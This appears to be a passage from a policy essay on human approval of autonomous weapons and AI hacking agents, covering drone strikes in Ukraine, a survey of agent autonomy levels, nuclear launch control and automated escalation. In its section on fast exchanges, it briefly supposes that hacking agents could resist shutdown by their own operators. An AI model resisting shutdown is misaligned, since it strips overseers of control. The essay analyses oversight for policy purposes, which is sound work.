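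An exception had apparently already occurred. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets within a selected area. He has a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do, but if his account is right, even specialists like Bondar didn't know about the attack months later.

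The best-documented case happened in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contacting an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it would attack.

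Investigators believe an operator programmed a Russian drone to fly to a gas station, where it was supposed to pick out the propane tanks by itself. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts think the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody approved the final approach. They don't show that AI chose the target, since an ordinary cruise missile can also fly to stored coordinates without a pilot. For evidence that AI chose it, the public has to rely on what Ukrainian experts say about the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar told the newspaper that the chips were the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI, according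 to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*.

The drone also didn't select the three victims. It hit a wall, and its debris killed them. A pilot might have avoided the wall, but might then have blown up the propane tanks. Russia's operators had already decided to attack a gas station, so a human in the loop probably wouldn't have protected the people there.

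Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths there by late August, when both armies used AI at scale only to home in on targets that people had chosen. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Attack agents run alone while defensive agents wait

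Researchers who build hacking agents have gone further than the armies in removing human approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 82 research systems by how much they do without a person.

| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
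| 2 | Does part of the work, but needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

83% of the offensive systems run without human approval, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the developers' caution rather than the systems' ability. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a computer can stop the computer owner's business, so developers keep a person involved.

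The gap probably overstates how far ahead attackers are. Offensive research agents often run in isolated test environments, where a mistake hurts nobody and an approval gate would only slow the experiment. Most also cover just the early part of an attack. The survey found 50 papers on exploiting weaknesses and three on getting stolen data out. Shahriar and colleagues count 30 of the 35 defensive systems as keeping an approval gate, but 20 of those 30 only advise or assist a person.

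Still, attackers and defenders have different incentives outside the laboratory too. If an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker may lose one intrusion out of many, while a mistake by a hospital's defensive agent could shut down the hospital. Because L in the formula is small for the attacker and large for the defender, the defender has good reason to keep an approval gate that the attacker drops.

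The delay can give an attacker time to do more harm. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent takes about 80 actions in the half hour an analyst might need to approve a response. Just Security also predicts that highly autonomous agents will remove a limit on the number of attacks. It cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian hacking in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. With enough capable agents, an attacker could attack a whole industry at once.

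Defenders can require human approval for some actions and automate others. Suppose software disconnects any laptop that behaves suspiciously, and 20 false alarms a day each take up 15 minutes of an employee's time. The company loses five hours of work a day, which may be acceptable if intruders are stopped immediately. A person approves this rule once, in advance, as a ship's captain does when switching on the automatic defences. It would be reckless to let the same software disconnect a hospital's patient records. The hospital could require human approval for that and keep someone on call who can answer within minutes.

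### Who can be bound, and who can check

A state can require its soldiers and spies to follow a human-approval rule, discipline those who don't, and refuse to buy weapons that don't allow human approval. A licensed security tester can lose a contract or licence for ignoring the rule, and a regulator can fine an AI company. Criminals already break the law by hacking, so another law about how they supervise their software won't restrain them.

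Rival states can bind one another only by agreement, and such agreements may not survive a threat of war. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute IFRI says in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is in a sense an autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it. Most countries have banned these mines by treaty. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted every available means of defending their borders.

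At least everybody knew they had left, because the treaty requires formal notice. But a state could abandon an approval rule secretly by changing a weapon's software. The weapon would look the same, and a rival who had inspected it couldn't be sure it would still work the same way later.

After an attack, outsiders can sometimes show that nobody approved a particular step, but rarely that somebody did. A drone without an antenna can't have received approval for its final choice of target, but an antenna in the wreckage doesn't prove that a pilot used it. An investigator who sees several hacking commands a second knows that nobody approved them one by one, but can't tell whether a person approved the plan. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when jamming cuts a drone off, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted.

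Detailed logs help when the overseer can demand them, as a tester's client or a state's own inspectors can. An enemy is unlikely to see the logs and would have reason to suspect they were forged.

This makes it hard to rely on reciprocity, but a state may have its own reasons to keep the rule. If human approval stops soldiers from shooting down their own planes or bombing a school by mistake, it does so whether or not the enemy requires it too. France, for example, maintains that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. The rule is harder to keep when it mainly protects foreigners and makes the state lose battles.

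A rule can also establish who is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". He argues that there may be nobody to prosecute when a drone kills unforeseeably, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Others hold that commanders remain responsible for whatever weapon they launch. Requiring a named officer to approve the area, the kind of target and the duration would make it easier to enforce that responsibility, since a court could examine what the officer knew. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants further measures, including enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Those would put pressure on people who can still change the weapon, whereas the officer may only be able to decide whether to launch it.

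### Human control of nuclear weapons

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Neither Washington nor Beijing can check whether the other complies with the rule, but each has strong reasons to comply anyway. One mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, so L is enormous. G is smaller for a country with submarines that would survive a first strike, because it can retaliate hours later. Even the Soviet Union, which feared that an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond, kept people involved. Its designers considered a fully automatic launch system in the 1980s, but the one they built, Perimeter, left the final step to officers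 in a bunker.

The 2024 statement is not a binding treaty, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't restrict software that detects attacks or advises leaders. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 came from a warning system. A similar alarm today could still reach a president who has only minutes to decide, and who might order a launch because of it.

### Exchanges too fast to stop

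Automated attacks could also lead to a war that nobody chose. Suppose two countries let software respond to cyberattacks, and each reply hits 1.5 times as many computers as the attack before it. If the first attack hits ten computers, the tenth reply hits about 580. At one reply a minute, this takes ten minutes, and the leaders may not yet know that anything has happened. If each reply hits only 0.8 times as many computers, the tenth hits about one and the exchange dies out.

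In this example, the size of the replies causes the escalation, and their speed keeps people from noticing in time. Software that never hits back harder than it was attacked would reduce the danger even without human approval. But it would have to judge the size of an attack correctly, and a computer that looks unimportant may belong to an enemy's nuclear command system.

Financial markets have already had a fast automated failure. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes while automated traders bought and sold among themselves. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two countries at war have no authority above them that can pause both sides.

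No hacking agent is known to have started such a spiral of escalation. Just Security treats accidental nuclear escalation as unlikely but potentially disastrous. It notes that decades of state hacking have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause or abort an operation. An autonomous operation might spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, before anyone could explain its purpose. Agents that can defeat an enemy's defences may also be good at resisting shutdown by their own operators.

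Just Security argues that states are unlikely to accept a complete ban on such agents. It recommends that states promise not to use the agents against nuclear command systems, and that the United States require executive-level authorisation for high-risk operations. The promise would be hard to verify, but it would give each government a rule for its own forces and make an accidental intrusion easier to explain as a mistake.

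A country can reduce the danger of a spiral even if its rival refuses to, because an automated exchange needs two sides that answer automatically. If one side blocks the attack but waits for a person to decide whether to hit back, the exchange pauses until that person decides. The country may suffer more damage during the wait if its defences fail. But a counterattack rarely repairs the computers already hit, so waiting an hour to retaliate usually does much less harm than waiting an hour to defend.
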